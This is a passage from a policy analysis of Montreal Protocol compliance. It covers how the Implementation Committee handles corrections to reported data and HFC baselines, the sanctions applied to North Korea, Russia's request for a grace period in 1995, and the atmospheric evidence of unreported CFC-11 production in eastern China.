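If none of these reasons applies, the Secretariat asks the government whether the figure is right. In July 2026 the Secretariat updated the committee on 13 suspected cases of excess consumption from earlier meetings. Six had ended when Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Sri Lanka, Uganda and Zambia corrected their data. Two more had ended when the parties revised the baselines of Morocco and of Bosnia and Herzegovina. Eight of the 13 cases were therefore resolved by changes to the figures rather than by lower consumption.

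Many of these corrections are probably honest. Importers often buy HFCs as blends under trade names, and officials may report the blend, its components or, as in Zambia, both. HFC names are also easy to confuse, and the Cook Islands once reported HFC-134a as HFC-143a. But the Secretariat writes to governments that appear to have broken their limits, so its queries are more likely to catch overstated consumption than understated consumption. A government that appears to comply because it understated its consumption may never hear from the Secretariat, and has less reason to look for the mistake.

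Trade records offer a partial check on understated figures. Exporting countries named the destination for 99 per cent of the exports they reported for 2024. In May 2026 the Secretariat sent each importing country the amounts that exporters reported shipping to it. Importers named the source for only 72 per cent of their imports, up from 53 per cent for 2015. Exporting countries receive the importers' figures only if they ask, and 25 of the 71 that the Secretariat invited to ask did so. A difference between the two sets of figures does not prove that either country misreported, since a cargo can leave in one year and arrive in the next. It is up to the governments to investigate.

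A country can correct an ordinary yearly figure fairly easily, by sending the new number in writing with a note explaining the change. The Democratic People's Republic of Korea reported HCFC production of 24.81 tonnes for 2021, against 24.80 allowed under its plan, and consumption of 58.03 tonnes, against 58.00. In March 2024 two of its representatives told the Secretariat in person that this was a calculation error, but the country never requested a correction, so the excess stayed on record. Much larger excesses followed for 2023, and these weighed more heavily in the parties' later decision to suspend trade.

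Tajikistan reported HFC consumption of 457,613 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2023, against a limit of 424,270. It attributed the rise to changes in its environmental laws rather than to a reporting mistake. The parties declared it in non-compliance and asked for a plan by the end of March 2026, which it had not sent by July. Cabo Verde reported consumption for 2024 that was almost three times its limit, and did not answer a letter in April 2026 or a reminder in June. The committee asked both countries to respond by 15 September.

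In November 2025 Tajikistan and Zambia received the same declaration, although Tajikistan had probably exceeded its limit and Zambia, on its corrected figures, had not. The committee had to use the figures it had, and Zambia had not given an explanation in time. The parties asked Zambia for an explanation first, and for a plan only "if appropriate".

### Evidence for a new baseline

The rules for correcting a baseline are stricter, because a higher baseline raises the country's limit in every later year. A country must ask the committee, which examines the request and recommends whether the parties should approve it. Decision XV/19 requires the country to say which baseline year is wrong and why, and to show why the new figure is right. The country must also describe how it collected and checked the data and send supporting documents, such as licences, invoices, customs and shipping papers,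 and survey reports. Economic and market data can also support the request.

Many HFC baselines were unreliable from the start. For most developing countries the baseline years are 2020 to 2022, but Morocco told the committee that separate customs codes for HFCs became available only in January 2022. Nigeria set up its licensing system in January 2021, but customs officers could not enforce it without the codes. Officials in these countries had to estimate imports that nobody had recorded properly.

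The table shows how the committee responded to some of the requests it considered in 2025 and 2026.

| Country | Requested change | Main evidence | Committee's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Total for 2020–2022 more than doubles | Invoices for all the changes | Accepted, July 2025 |
| Tuvalu | Total for 2020–2022 rises from 817 to 2,142 tonnes | Survey answers and a letter from the national ozone office | Accepted, July 2025 |
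| Morocco | Baseline rises 42% | Import and export invoices, survey questionnaires | Accepted, November 2025 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 2022 figure rises 4.6% | Packing lists, a road transport document, a customs report | Accepted, November 2025 |
| Brazil | 2022 figure falls 12% | Records from the electronic licensing system | Accepted, November 2025 |
| Belize | Baseline falls 67% | Import licences and invoices | Accepted, July 2026 |
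| Somalia | 2022 figure rises 172% | A verification report | Insufficient, November 2025 and July 2026 |
| Mali | Baseline rises 273.5% | Signed declarations from importers | Insufficient, July 2026 |

The outcome depends on the evidence, not on the size of the change. Nigeria obtained a very large increase because it had invoices for all of it. Bosnia and Herzegovina's request was small and also well documented. Officials had recorded one company's import under 2023 instead of 2022 because it cleared customs late, and a customs officer had entered the wrong tariff codes for another company. The country explained each mistake and supplied papers from the time of the shipments.

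When the committee first finds the evidence for a request insufficient, it usually asks for more documents. In October 2024 it found nine requests for new HFC baselines poorly supported. By July 2025 it had accepted seven, the Cook Islands had withdrawn its request, and only Armenia's was still open.

Guinea also succeeded on its second attempt. In July 2025 it had invoices for about 90 per cent of its proposed consumption for 2020 and about half for 2021 and 2022. The committee asked for more. A fire had destroyed customs records and some importers could not find their invoices, so Guinea sent importers' reports listing the cylinders they had brought in, with their contents and weight. The Secretariat found that the amounts added up to the claimed total, and the committee accepted the request in November.

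The committee was more lenient with Tuvalu, where a survey had found that four new importers had brought in refrigerants without a licence. None of Tuvalu's importers could produce invoices, and one had gone out of business. At the committee's request, the national ozone office sent a letter during the meeting saying that it had confidence in the data, and the committee approved the change. Mali's signed declarations from importers were not obviously weaker evidence. The smaller quantity may have made the difference, though the members didn't say so. Tuvalu's change came to 1,325 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over three years, less than a thousandth of what Mali reported for 2024 alone.

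Decision XV/19 requires the same evidence whether a country wants a higher baseline or a lower one. Belize provided it. Nearly all of its error was in 2021, where the figure was revised from 1,137,903 to 112,035 tonnes. The Secretariat repeated the reconciliation and got the same amounts as Belize. This confirmed the arithmetic, but it relied on documents Belize had supplied. The Cook Islands, which had mixed up two refrigerants, asked for a baseline 12 per cent lower. When the committee asked for more documents, the country withdrew its request and kept a baseline that, by its own account, was too high. Kyoto's reviewers could have lowered such a figure themselves.

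### Armenia's HFC baseline

Armenia asked to revise its figures for 2020, 2021 and 2022, which would raise its baseline by 56 per cent, or 266,218 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The committee discussed the request at five consecutive meetings from 2024 to 2026 and found the evidence insufficient each time.

Armenia had a plausible reason for its poor records. It shares a customs territory with Russia, Kazakhstan and the other members of the Eurasian Economic Union, and does not monitor trade with them at the border. Shipments of controlled substances should still carry a permit from the destination country, but Armenia's representative admitted that enforcement had been weak. Many buyers had also ordered refrigerants from two Russia-based online marketplaces.

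For the July 2025 meeting, Armenia sent an invoice from one importer, covering 33 of the 249 tonnes (by weight) in the proposed revision for one of the years. Armenia wanted the invoice kept confidential, so the Secretariat did not circulate it in advance, but committee members could ask to see it. The members were more concerned about the lack of evidence for the other 216 tonnes than about the secrecy.

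Armenia then wrote to both marketplaces. One used AI tools to search its records and found 7 tonnes delivered to Armenia between 2020 and 2025, but warned that the list was not exhaustive. The other supplied no data. At the committee's next meeting, Armenia's representative estimated that 90 per cent of all purchases had gone through the two marketplaces. If she was right, either the search had missed most of the sales or the second marketplace had handled them, and in either case the committee had no figure it could check.

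Armenia's proposed baseline came from a survey of HFC use in different sectors. Such surveys had exposed most of the faulty baselines the committee was considering, but one member pointed out that they don't measure what the treaty limits. They count refrigerant in equipment and stocks, while consumption under the treaty is calculated from production and trade. A technician may, for example, use gas in 2022 that was imported three years earlier. The survey could therefore cast doubt on Armenia's original figures without establishing the correct ones.

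Members disagreed about what they could reasonably expect. Some said Armenia had made strenuous efforts and that some of the records would never exist. Others worried about the precedent for countries in similar customs unions. When the committee accepted Guinea's request at the same meeting, some members asked why it should treat Guinea differently, since Guinea's figures had discrepancies too. Others replied that the gap in Armenia's evidence was much larger.

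The members eventually found another way to get evidence. The Multilateral Fund already pays independent experts to verify the consumption of countries that receive its support. The experts interview customs officers, importers and the national ozone office, and compare their records. The Fund allows countries to include their baseline years in the verification, and the committee invited Armenia either to do so or to supply the missing documents. Armenia chose verification, and the Fund had approved it by July 2026. The UN Industrial Development Organization, which will arrange the work, was then waiting for the money. The results should arrive in 2027, and Armenia can then keep its request or change it to match what the experts find.

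This kind of inspection resembles the visits that Kyoto's enforcement branch relied on, but the country itself requests it and the Fund pays for it. It is also slow. Armenia's original baseline will remain in force for at least three years after the committee first considered the request. Armenia had not reported its 2024 data, so nobody could tell whether it had exceeded the limit based on that baseline.

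A verification report alone may not be enough. It was Somalia's only supporting document in 2025, and the committee wanted papers to back it up. Somalia replied in July 2026 that some were hard to obtain because its National Intelligence and Security Agency keeps the records of imported chemicals and certain gases. The committee allowed more time and repeated that it could receive confidential documents under rules of professional secrecy. Somalia knew about those rules but still feared that some information would be impossible to get.

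Mali and Somalia were to send more evidence for the committee's next meeting, preferably by 15 September 2026. Belize's lower baseline needs the approval of the Meeting of the Parties in November.

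## The money and status behind Montreal's assistance

A developing country that ignores the Implementation Committee's requests can damage its reputation and lose its Article 5 status, along with the money that comes with it, because the parties have made that status depend on reporting. The parties can also cut off the country's trade in the chemicals concerned.

### The indicative list of measures

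When the parties adopted the non-compliance procedure in 1992, they attached an "indicative list" of measures they might take when a state is in breach. Item A is assistance. Item B is a caution, a formal warning that the parties will consider tougher measures if the breach continues. Item C is suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, in line with international law on suspending treaties.

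The parties have suspended a country's rights under item C only once, against North Korea in November 2025. IISD (2025) reported that the meeting adopted all nine decisions the committee had proposed, and only the one on North Korea suspended any rights. Cautions are more common, and North Korea alone had already received three. Assistance is hard to count because much of it reaches countries through ordinary Fund projects, whether or not the committee has a case open against them.

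Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, explains why the list is so loose. Some governments, led by Norway, wanted a tougher system, but the legal experts who drafted the procedure could agree only on a list of possibilities. Many developing countries had joined because the treaty restricts trade with non-members, and were unsure how to meet its limits. The United States did not want a procedure that could find it in breach over its contributions to the Fund.

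Victor thought the list had not changed any state's behaviour and never would. But he concluded that the committee's soft approach was "made more effective by the existence of a 'hard' edge", which in the cases he studied came from money and status.

### What the Fund pays for

In the 1990s, a developing country's programme with the Fund typically included a grant to collect or estimate its baseline data, and outside consultants often did the work. Other grants helped governments build the capacity to report every year. Victor judged that this money did far more for reporting in developing countries than the committee did.

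The Fund still pays for this kind of work. In KT Press' *Rwanda PM* (2026), UNEP's deputy head, Elizabeth Maruma Mrema, says the Fund has helped governments set up reporting systems and strengthen their regulations. The Fund has approved at least 91 first-stage plans for reducing HFCs. As one of the Fund's agencies, UNEP helped Mali develop its import licensing system.

Countries send the Fund a separate yearly report on their consumption. For 2024, 126 of them used a new online system, which UNEP says has reduced errors. Matching these figures with Article 7 data remains difficult, partly because the two reports treat refrigerant blends differently.

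The Fund pays for HFC plans in instalments and can ask for evidence before paying the next one. In the case of Armenia's disputed baseline, the independent check on the country's consumption should be ready in time to accompany its next request for money. Armenia therefore has a financial reason to cooperate with the experts, even though nobody has threatened it.

That incentive depends on how much money the Fund has to offer. It received a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the following three years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried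 over. This is 28 per cent less than in the previous period, so the Fund has less money to give countries that cooperate or withhold from those that don't.

### Temporary status and the case of Mauritania

To qualify under Article 5, a country had to be developing and consume less than a set amount of ozone-depleting chemicals per person. Nobody could apply the consumption limit to a country that had sent no data. At first the Secretariat used its own estimates, and countries that had not reported held the status only temporarily.

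In 1994 the parties decided that a country would lose its funding if it had not reported baseline data within a year of having an approved country programme and a project to strengthen its institutions. Losing Article 5 status would also have ended the ten-year delay that developing countries had for phasing out the main chemicals. A government with no phase-out duty could therefore end up in breach because it had not reported its data.

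In the period Victor studied, which ended in December 1995, the committee made this threat only against Mauritania. After Mauritania had repeatedly failed to report, the committee recommended withdrawing its status. Mauritania sent the data within days, shortly before the parties were to vote on the draft decision.

Such a quick response suggests that the government already had the figures or could estimate them, which the treaty allowed. It doesn't show that the figures were right. In those years neither the Secretariat nor any government formally questioned the accuracy of any country's data, and the committee did not try to check it.

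The rule covered baseline data but not annual reports, and Victor's figures allow a rough comparison of the two. By the end of 1995, every developing country with a long-standing programme from the Fund had supplied its baseline data. Meanwhile, annual reporting was getting worse. A third of all parties had not sent their 1992 data by 1994, and about half had not sent their 1993 data by 1995. The threat may explain some of this difference, but consultants can compile a baseline once, while annual reports need an office that keeps working after the consultants leave.

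The committee could also get results without threatening anyone's funding. In 1993, before the rule existed, it invited nine countries to explain why they had not reported baseline data. Six came, but Maldives, Togo, and Trinidad and Tobago did not. Five countries brought the data or sent them shortly before the meeting. Victor thinks that embarrassment works when compliance is fairly easy, and that harder cases also need economic or political pressure.

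Making status depend on data also gave some governments a reason to revise their numbers. In 1995 five developing countries appeared to consume too much per person to qualify under Article 5. Kuwait then said its figure for halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, contained a typing error. Lebanon disputed the population statistics. The corrections brought both countries back below the threshold. Both corrections may have been accurate, but the committee had no practice of checking such claims.

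Temporary classification continued after these early cases. UNEP's list of decisions includes one from 2003 on countries that were temporarily classified under Article 5 and had not met their reporting duties.

### Russia asks for five more years

Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Poland and Bulgaria did not count as developing countries, so they had neither the extra time nor access to the Fund. They were due to stop almost all consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and two other chemicals by 1 January 1996. In mid-1995 Russia, on behalf of all five, asked the Meeting of the Parties for a five-year grace period.

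The request went to the Implementation Committee instead, which treated it as five countries reporting themselves. These were the first formal cases under the procedure, and the committee considered each country separately. Poland and Bulgaria thought they might still meet the deadline. The committee told Belarus, Russia and Ukraine to prepare plans for returning to compliance, then found all three plans inadequate. It asked for more technical detail and clearer political commitments.

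The committee also wanted Russia's missing data. It had questioned Russia about the gaps two years earlier, and Russia had not responded even to repeated requests for estimates. Russia supplied its full baseline data only after the committee made this a condition for approving the country's plan.

The committee had no money of its own, but its approval mattered because the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund outside the Montreal Protocol, had set aside money for these countries. The GEF would not approve further projects in Belarus, Russia or Ukraine until the committee and the parties had broadly accepted their plans. The parties also decided that if questions arose over a country's reports or actions, payments should depend on settling them with the committee.

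Trade was more contentious. The committee proposed limits on exports of ozone-depleting chemicals from all three countries. Belarus and Ukraine, which produced none, agreed. Russia was the only major CFC producer in the former Soviet Union and hoped to earn foreign currency by recycling these chemicals and selling them abroad. It also wanted to keep exporting to developing countries for their "basic domestic needs", as the treaty allowed.

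Some developing countries wanted a stricter ban, but their changes made the text more ambiguous. The final decision allowed trade among the former Soviet states and prohibited them from re-exporting Russian chemicals to anyone else, but it did not clearly ban direct Russian exports to developing countries. Russia objected strongly, and the parties recorded the decision as adopted "by consensus" with one country dissenting. Victor thought other countries' import controls might matter more than Russia's lax export controls, and the decision gave those countries grounds to refuse Russian shipments.

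On one reading of the text, Victor saw the restrictions on Russia as the first substantial use of trade sanctions within the treaty. UNEP, however, counts the 2025 decision on North Korea as the first use of item C, the suspension of rights under the treaty. The restrictions on Russia were conditions attached to a plan, and the parties did not formally suspend Russia's rights.

The parties were also lenient about Russia's debt to the Multilateral Fund. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed half of the $119 million in unpaid contributions, and the parties informally set the debt aside while they dealt with the phase-out. Pressing for payment might have discouraged the three countries from coming forward, and they needed outside money themselves.

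The Russian data support Victor's argument fairly well, because years of polite requests had failed and a condition tied to money succeeded. But Russia also had more reason to report in 1995, when it wanted more time and a grant, than in 1993, when it gained little by reporting. The export limits are weaker evidence, since Russia rejected them and their meaning was unclear. Many observers privately doubted Russia's figures, and nobody had an independent way to verify them. Victor's study ends before the countries had carried out their plans, so it can show that the pressure produced data and promises, but not that it ended the use of CFCs.

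### North Korea loses its trade rights

North Korea, formally the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, is an Article 5 party and in principle eligible for help. In 2020 the parties found that it had exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019. They accepted a plan for it to return to compliance by 2023 and cautioned it that they would consider item C if it failed.

The country kept to the plan in 2020 and 2022. The table shows the other years in tonnes weighted by damage to the ozone layer, with figures from UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/12*.

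| Year | Production reported | Production limit | Consumption reported | Consumption limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.81 | 24.80 | 58.03 | 58.00 |
| 2023 | 24.77 | 0 | 57.76 | 33.20 |
| 2024 | 21.61 | 17.9 | 51.43 | 50.7 |

North Korea's excess in 2021 was trivial. It should have stopped production altogether in 2023, but it produced almost as much as before. In 2024 it was subject to the treaty's general limits, which were looser than the last step of the plan. By then production had fallen by 13 per cent and consumption by 11 per cent, so consumption was only 1.4 per cent over the limit, though production was still 21 per cent over.

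The parties repeated their caution in 2023 and 2024. A North Korean representative attended the committee's meeting in July 2025, but the committee still wanted an explanation of the figures, a progress report on national policies and a revised plan. It set a deadline of 15 September and, according to UNEP, warned that it would otherwise recommend that the parties consider item C. North Korea did not supply what the committee asked for, and in November the parties suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other members, "in order to assist" it in returning to compliance.

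The suspension lasts until the committee finds, from the country's own Article 7 data, that the country is back within its limits, unless the parties decide otherwise. North Korea therefore has to report its data to recover its trade rights. But the condition gives it a reason to report a low number, and the committee has no inspectors to check that number.

In December 2025 North Korea called the suspension wholly unacceptable. It said its plan had depended on the return of equipment and technical assistance, which never came. In July 2026 it told the Secretariat that it could not comply because United Nations Security Council sanctions had blocked the technical and financial help it was entitled to as an Article 5 party.

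This explanation helps North Korea's case, and its original plan had not explicitly mentioned the sanctions. But UNEP and the UN Industrial Development Organization, which had both worked in the country, confirmed that the sanctions had stopped all their earlier projects there on HCFCs and institutional capacity. UNEP could still offer information or a place at a regional meeting, but North Korea had not asked for either. The lower figures for 2024 also suggest that the country could make some reductions without outside help.

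The parties' suspension of HCFC trade with North Korea probably had little economic effect, because reported trade had already almost disappeared. No country had reported exporting HCFCs there since 2021, and only a few reported small imports from North Korea in 2025.

By July 2026 the Secretariat was trying to re-establish contact with North Korea. After several failed attempts, its staff had met an official from the country's mission to Thailand during a treaty meeting in Bangkok. One committee member suggested asking a country with better relations to mediate. The committee urged North Korea to set up a reliable channel of communication, and told the Secretariat to look for a third party if it had no adequate reply within 60 days. The committee had already applied its toughest measure and was again looking for ways to offer assistance, so it also asked for a summary of what the UN sanctions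 allowed and a study of whether an online workshop was feasible.

Victor's finding that pressure strengthens cooperation applies less well to North Korea, where there was little cooperation to strengthen. Three cautions and a suspension had not brought the country back into compliance by mid-2026. Mauritania could keep its status by sending data, and Russia could get a grant by improving its plan. But North Korea could not count on funding even if it did what the committee asked, because the Security Council controlled the sanctions that had stopped the projects.

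### Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Mali

Saint Vincent and the Grenadines' HFC excess was proportionally much larger than North Korea's latest excess. The country reported consuming HFCs equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, against a limit of 25,280, and proposed to return to compliance by 2035. In November 2025 the parties declared it in non-compliance, rejected that date and asked for a new plan once the Fund had approved the country's programme for reducing HFCs.

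The country's revised plan, prepared with UNEP's help, moved the date forward to 2027. UNEP's account mentions no threat to the country's funding, so a firm refusal from the other governments may have been enough. The government also had a practical reason to stay on good terms with the Fund, because it intended to submit its HFC programme in December 2026.

The government restricted imports in January 2025, ten months before the parties declared the country in non-compliance, so the declaration can't explain why consumption fell within the limit that year. The restrictions made it hard to service existing equipment in an economy that depends on tourism, so the government raised the import quota again for 2026. The new plan allows for the possibility that compliance may not last until 2027.

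Mali was even further over its limit, yet in November 2025 the parties let it choose between submitting a plan to reduce consumption and showing that its baseline was wrong. It challenged the baseline, and the committee gave it more time to find evidence. UNEP told the members that Mali was very responsive and was active in regional meetings, where licensing was a major topic. The UNEP staff who help countries with compliance were also helping Mali collect and check its data.

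The parties were therefore harsher with North Korea, which had broken its commitments in several years and left requests unanswered, than with Mali, whose reported excess was far larger. If Mali really could not retrieve the missing papers, a threat would not have produced them, and withdrawing funding would have left less money for keeping better records in future.

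## Reports that passed review while emissions said otherwise

North Korea lost its trade rights because of production it had reported itself. If it had left that production out of its Article 7 data, it would have appeared to comply, and the Implementation Committee would probably have had no case. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) points out that the committee considers excess production only when a country has reported it. Kyoto's reviewers could miss a similar omission, because a factory missing from national statistics can also be missing from an inventory that passes review.

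Scientists can measure a gas in the air whether or not anyone has reported it. The best-documented conflict between such measurements and the official figures concerns CFC-11, which manufacturers used mostly to make insulating foam. Countries had agreed to stop producing CFCs by 2010, apart from exempt uses such as feedstock, and their reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006.

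### A slowdown at the remote stations

CFC-11 continues to leak from old foam and cooling equipment for decades after production ends. As the amount left in them shrinks, emissions should fall and the concentration in the air should drop faster each year. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the decline had slowed instead. At remote sites run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

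To turn concentrations into emissions, the researchers had to estimate how much of the gas breaks down in the upper atmosphere:

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

The concentration was about 230 parts per trillion, and each part per trillion corresponds to roughly 23,000 tonnes, so the atmosphere held about 5.3 million tonnes. The study assumed an average lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 92,000 tonnes broke down each year. But the total in the air fell by only about 23,000 tonnes a year, so new emissions must have made up the other 69,000.

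The study's own model put emissions at 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, up from 54,000 for 2002 to 2012, a rise of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. The ± ranges here and below are one standard deviation, so there is roughly a one in three chance that the true value lies outside the range.

An error in the estimated destruction causes an equal error in the calculated emissions. If a change in air circulation had reduced the breakdown by 10,000 tonnes, the calculated emissions would be 10,000 tonnes too high. The researchers tested this with two three-dimensional models that used weather records, and concluded that the rise might be up to 50 per cent smaller than calculated. But changes in circulation could not explain all of it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, and the models reproduced that growth only when emissions increased.

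Samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii suggested that the CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. Two other industrial gases that the region emits in large quantities had risen and fallen together in the samples every autumn since 2009. After 2012, CFC-11 tended to rise and fall with them, which it had not done before. The researchers also ran a transport model backwards over the 30 days before each sample, and it traced the polluted air to eastern Asia. Hawaii is too far away for this method to identify a country or measure its emissions.

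### Tracing the rise to eastern China

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park et al., 2019) used data from stations much closer to the suspected source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Instruments there take readings often enough to detect a plume of polluted air as it passes. For each reading, a transport model run backwards in time calculates how strongly emissions from each area would have affected it. The researchers then adjust a provisional map of emissions until the modelled concentrations match the measured ones, a method known as inversion.

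"Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations" (2019) estimated that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The paper found no significant increase in other regions with suitable data, but many regions lacked such data.

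The rest of the rise therefore had no identified source. It could have come from another part of China or from one or more other countries, and some of it may have been error in the global estimate. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the study also could not determine which industry was responsible. Earlier reports by the Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times had suggested that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11.

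### From emissions to unreported production

A rise in emissions does not in itself breach the Montreal Protocol, which limits production and consumption. CFC-11 emissions could have risen legally if old foam had started to release the gas more quickly, for instance because builders were demolishing more insulated buildings. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues considered this improbable because the rate of release from old products would have had to double in 15 years. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in the developed countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Factories can create some CFC-11 by accident while making other chemicals, but the researchers expected the amount to be small and thought operators would capture most of it. They concluded that somebody was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

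It is much harder to say how much new CFC-11 was produced, because most of it probably went into foam, which traps a large part of the gas. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) used industry estimates that 4 to 10 per cent escapes during production and another 17 to 50 per cent while manufacturers make the foam. On those figures, between about 20 and 55 tonnes of every 100 reach the air by the time the foam is made. The study put unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year on average between 2013 and 2018, far more than the rise in emissions. The range is wide because nobody knew what kinds of foam the CFC-11 went into, or exactly how much the old stock would have emitted without the new production.

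These measurements cannot show whether the Chinese government knew its figures were wrong when it submitted them. Its report could have left out illegal factories because the government had not found them, because local officials had protected them, or because a national official had decided not to count them. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere would be the same in each case. A compute declaration could be incomplete for any of the same reasons if a company built a data centre without telling its government.

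### China's inspections and the fall in emissions

Caixin Global's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) reported that the Chinese government acknowledged underground production and use but maintained that it could not have been large enough to explain the emissions researchers had calculated. China told the parties' meetings in 2018 and 2019 that its inspections had found only very small amounts, according to a press release carried by idw, a German science news service. Arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities followed. HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that the environment ministry rejected the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties for illegal producers.

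China's inspection results don't strictly contradict the atmospheric estimates, which cover several earlier years. Inspectors find only the factories operating and the stock present on the day they visit, and a small producer may have closed or moved by then. The amounts seized are therefore a minimum for what China's illegal producers made. But the inspections provided no production figure to compare with the estimates. In 2021, Montzka and colleagues wrote that the world still lacked an accurate account of CFC-11 production and use since 2010.

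By then emissions had fallen sharply. The same study found a global drop of 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about the level of 2008–2012. Two independent networks of stations recorded the change. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 levels no longer rose and fell with those of the other industrial gases in autumn 2019. After correcting the earlier years for changes in air circulation, the researchers still found a rise of 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes between 2008–2012 and 2014–2018. Their 2018 warning that the rise might be half as large had probably been too cautious.

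| Quantity | Estimate, tonnes a year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in global emissions, 2002–2012 to 2014–2016 | 13,000 ± 5,000 | Remote stations and a simple atmospheric model |
| Rise in emissions from eastern mainland China, 2008–2012 to 2014–2017 | 7,000 ± 3,000 | Two nearby stations and transport models |
| Average unreported production worldwide, 2013–2018 | 25,000 to 100,000 | Excess emissions and assumptions about foam |
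| Fall in global emissions, 2018 to 2019 | 18,000 ± 6,000 | Remote stations, corrected for air circulation |

The researchers thought that stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere had probably caused the fall. The timing fits, since emissions fell after the first study drew attention to the problem and before the pandemic reduced industrial activity. But the researchers attributed only 60 ± 30 per cent of the fall to eastern China, so unidentified producers elsewhere may also have stopped.

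By the start of 2020, unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's stock of CFC-11, and the gas held in foam will continue to leak for many years. Emissions had started to rise in about 2013, and the first study appeared in May 2018, so illegal producers had roughly five years before anyone published firm evidence that they existed.

### No case before the Implementation Committee

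The parties responded to the 2018 study by asking their technical experts for a report on the unexpected emissions. In 2019 the Ozone Secretariat wrote the Implementation Committee a paper on illegal production, illegal trade and possible gaps in the non-compliance procedure. The committee does not appear to have ever opened a non-compliance case against China over CFC-11.

The Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure usually starts with a country's own report of an excess, and China had reported none. Another government could have made a complaint and offered the 2019 study as supporting information, but its accusation would have relied on an estimate that ranged from 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes. China could have replied that its authorities were already closing the factories.

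The legal status of illegal production was also unclear. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, the Secretariat found that the parties had never defined illegal production or treated it as a compliance issue. The treaty limits a country's production, and it would be strange if a government could meet those limits by leaving out factories that break its own laws. But counting their output might discourage the government from looking for them, since each discovery would be evidence of its own breach.

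Emissions returned to their earlier level even though there was no declaration of non-compliance, corrective plan or suspension of trade. Publicity and Chinese law enforcement seem to have caused most of the decline, although their effects are hard to separate. This approach depended on a government willing to act against its own producers. It also left no formal finding on how much CFC-11 China had produced, or on whether its past reports needed correcting.

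### HFC-23 and other unexplained gaps

For HFC-23, the suspected problem is at factories that governments already know about. The gas is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for other chemicals. Factories can capture and destroy it. The parties' scientific panels are to analyse the discrepancy between reported and measured emissions. The Environmental Investigation Agency also points to record concentrations of the gas in the atmosphere.

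A factory might have installed an incinerator but not run it all the time, or it might have overstated how much gas it destroyed. Some sources might also be unreported. A global total cannot show which explanation is right. An inspector would know where to start, because HCFC-22 factories are large and legal, whereas investigators first had to find the illegal CFC-11 producers.

Research on two other chemicals shows that the evidence often can't identify which country is responsible for a rise in emissions. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that global emissions of HCFC-141b, another chemical used in foam, rose by 3,000 ± 1,200 tonnes a year between 2017 and 2020. The central estimate for eastern China was a rise of 1,000 tonnes, but the range ran from a fall of 2,900 to a rise of 3,800, so the region could have caused all of the global increase or none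 of it.

*Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* added up regional emission estimates for carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent and raw material. Eastern Asia, the United States, Western Europe and Australia together emitted about 23,000 tonnes a year, while the global estimate was 38,000. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the 15,000-tonne gap may partly be error. But the study lists India, eastern Europe, Russia and South America as poorly monitored, and even the Gosan station mostly detects emissions from the east of China. Emissions that reach no suitable station still contribute to the global total, but nobody can assign them to a country.

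### Proposals to improve monitoring and reporting

More stations would reduce this problem. The Conversation (2019) reported that the CFC-11 research had exposed shortcomings in the regional networks, and the parties have since decided to evaluate sites for new stations. By July 2026, according to UNEP, the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee had set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects and $1.8 million to help keep three other planned stations running. It had also approved the World Meteorological Organization as one of the Fund's implementing agencies. The two sums total a little over 1 per cent of the Fund's money for 2024 to 2026.

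The Secretariat also reviewed 100 national licensing systems in 2025. Only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, although export licences are mandatory under the treaty, and only 25 were fully electronic and connected to customs clearance. Nobody routinely checks whether these systems work. The Fund sometimes covers them in its verifications, but it selects only 20 per cent of low-consuming countries for these.

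The Environmental Investigation Agency wants minimum standards for licensing, periodic checks of national systems, and a central database that would let an importing country approve each shipment in advance. These changes would make smuggling harder but would help less in a case like CFC-11, because a factory that sells to foam makers in its own country needs no import or export licence.

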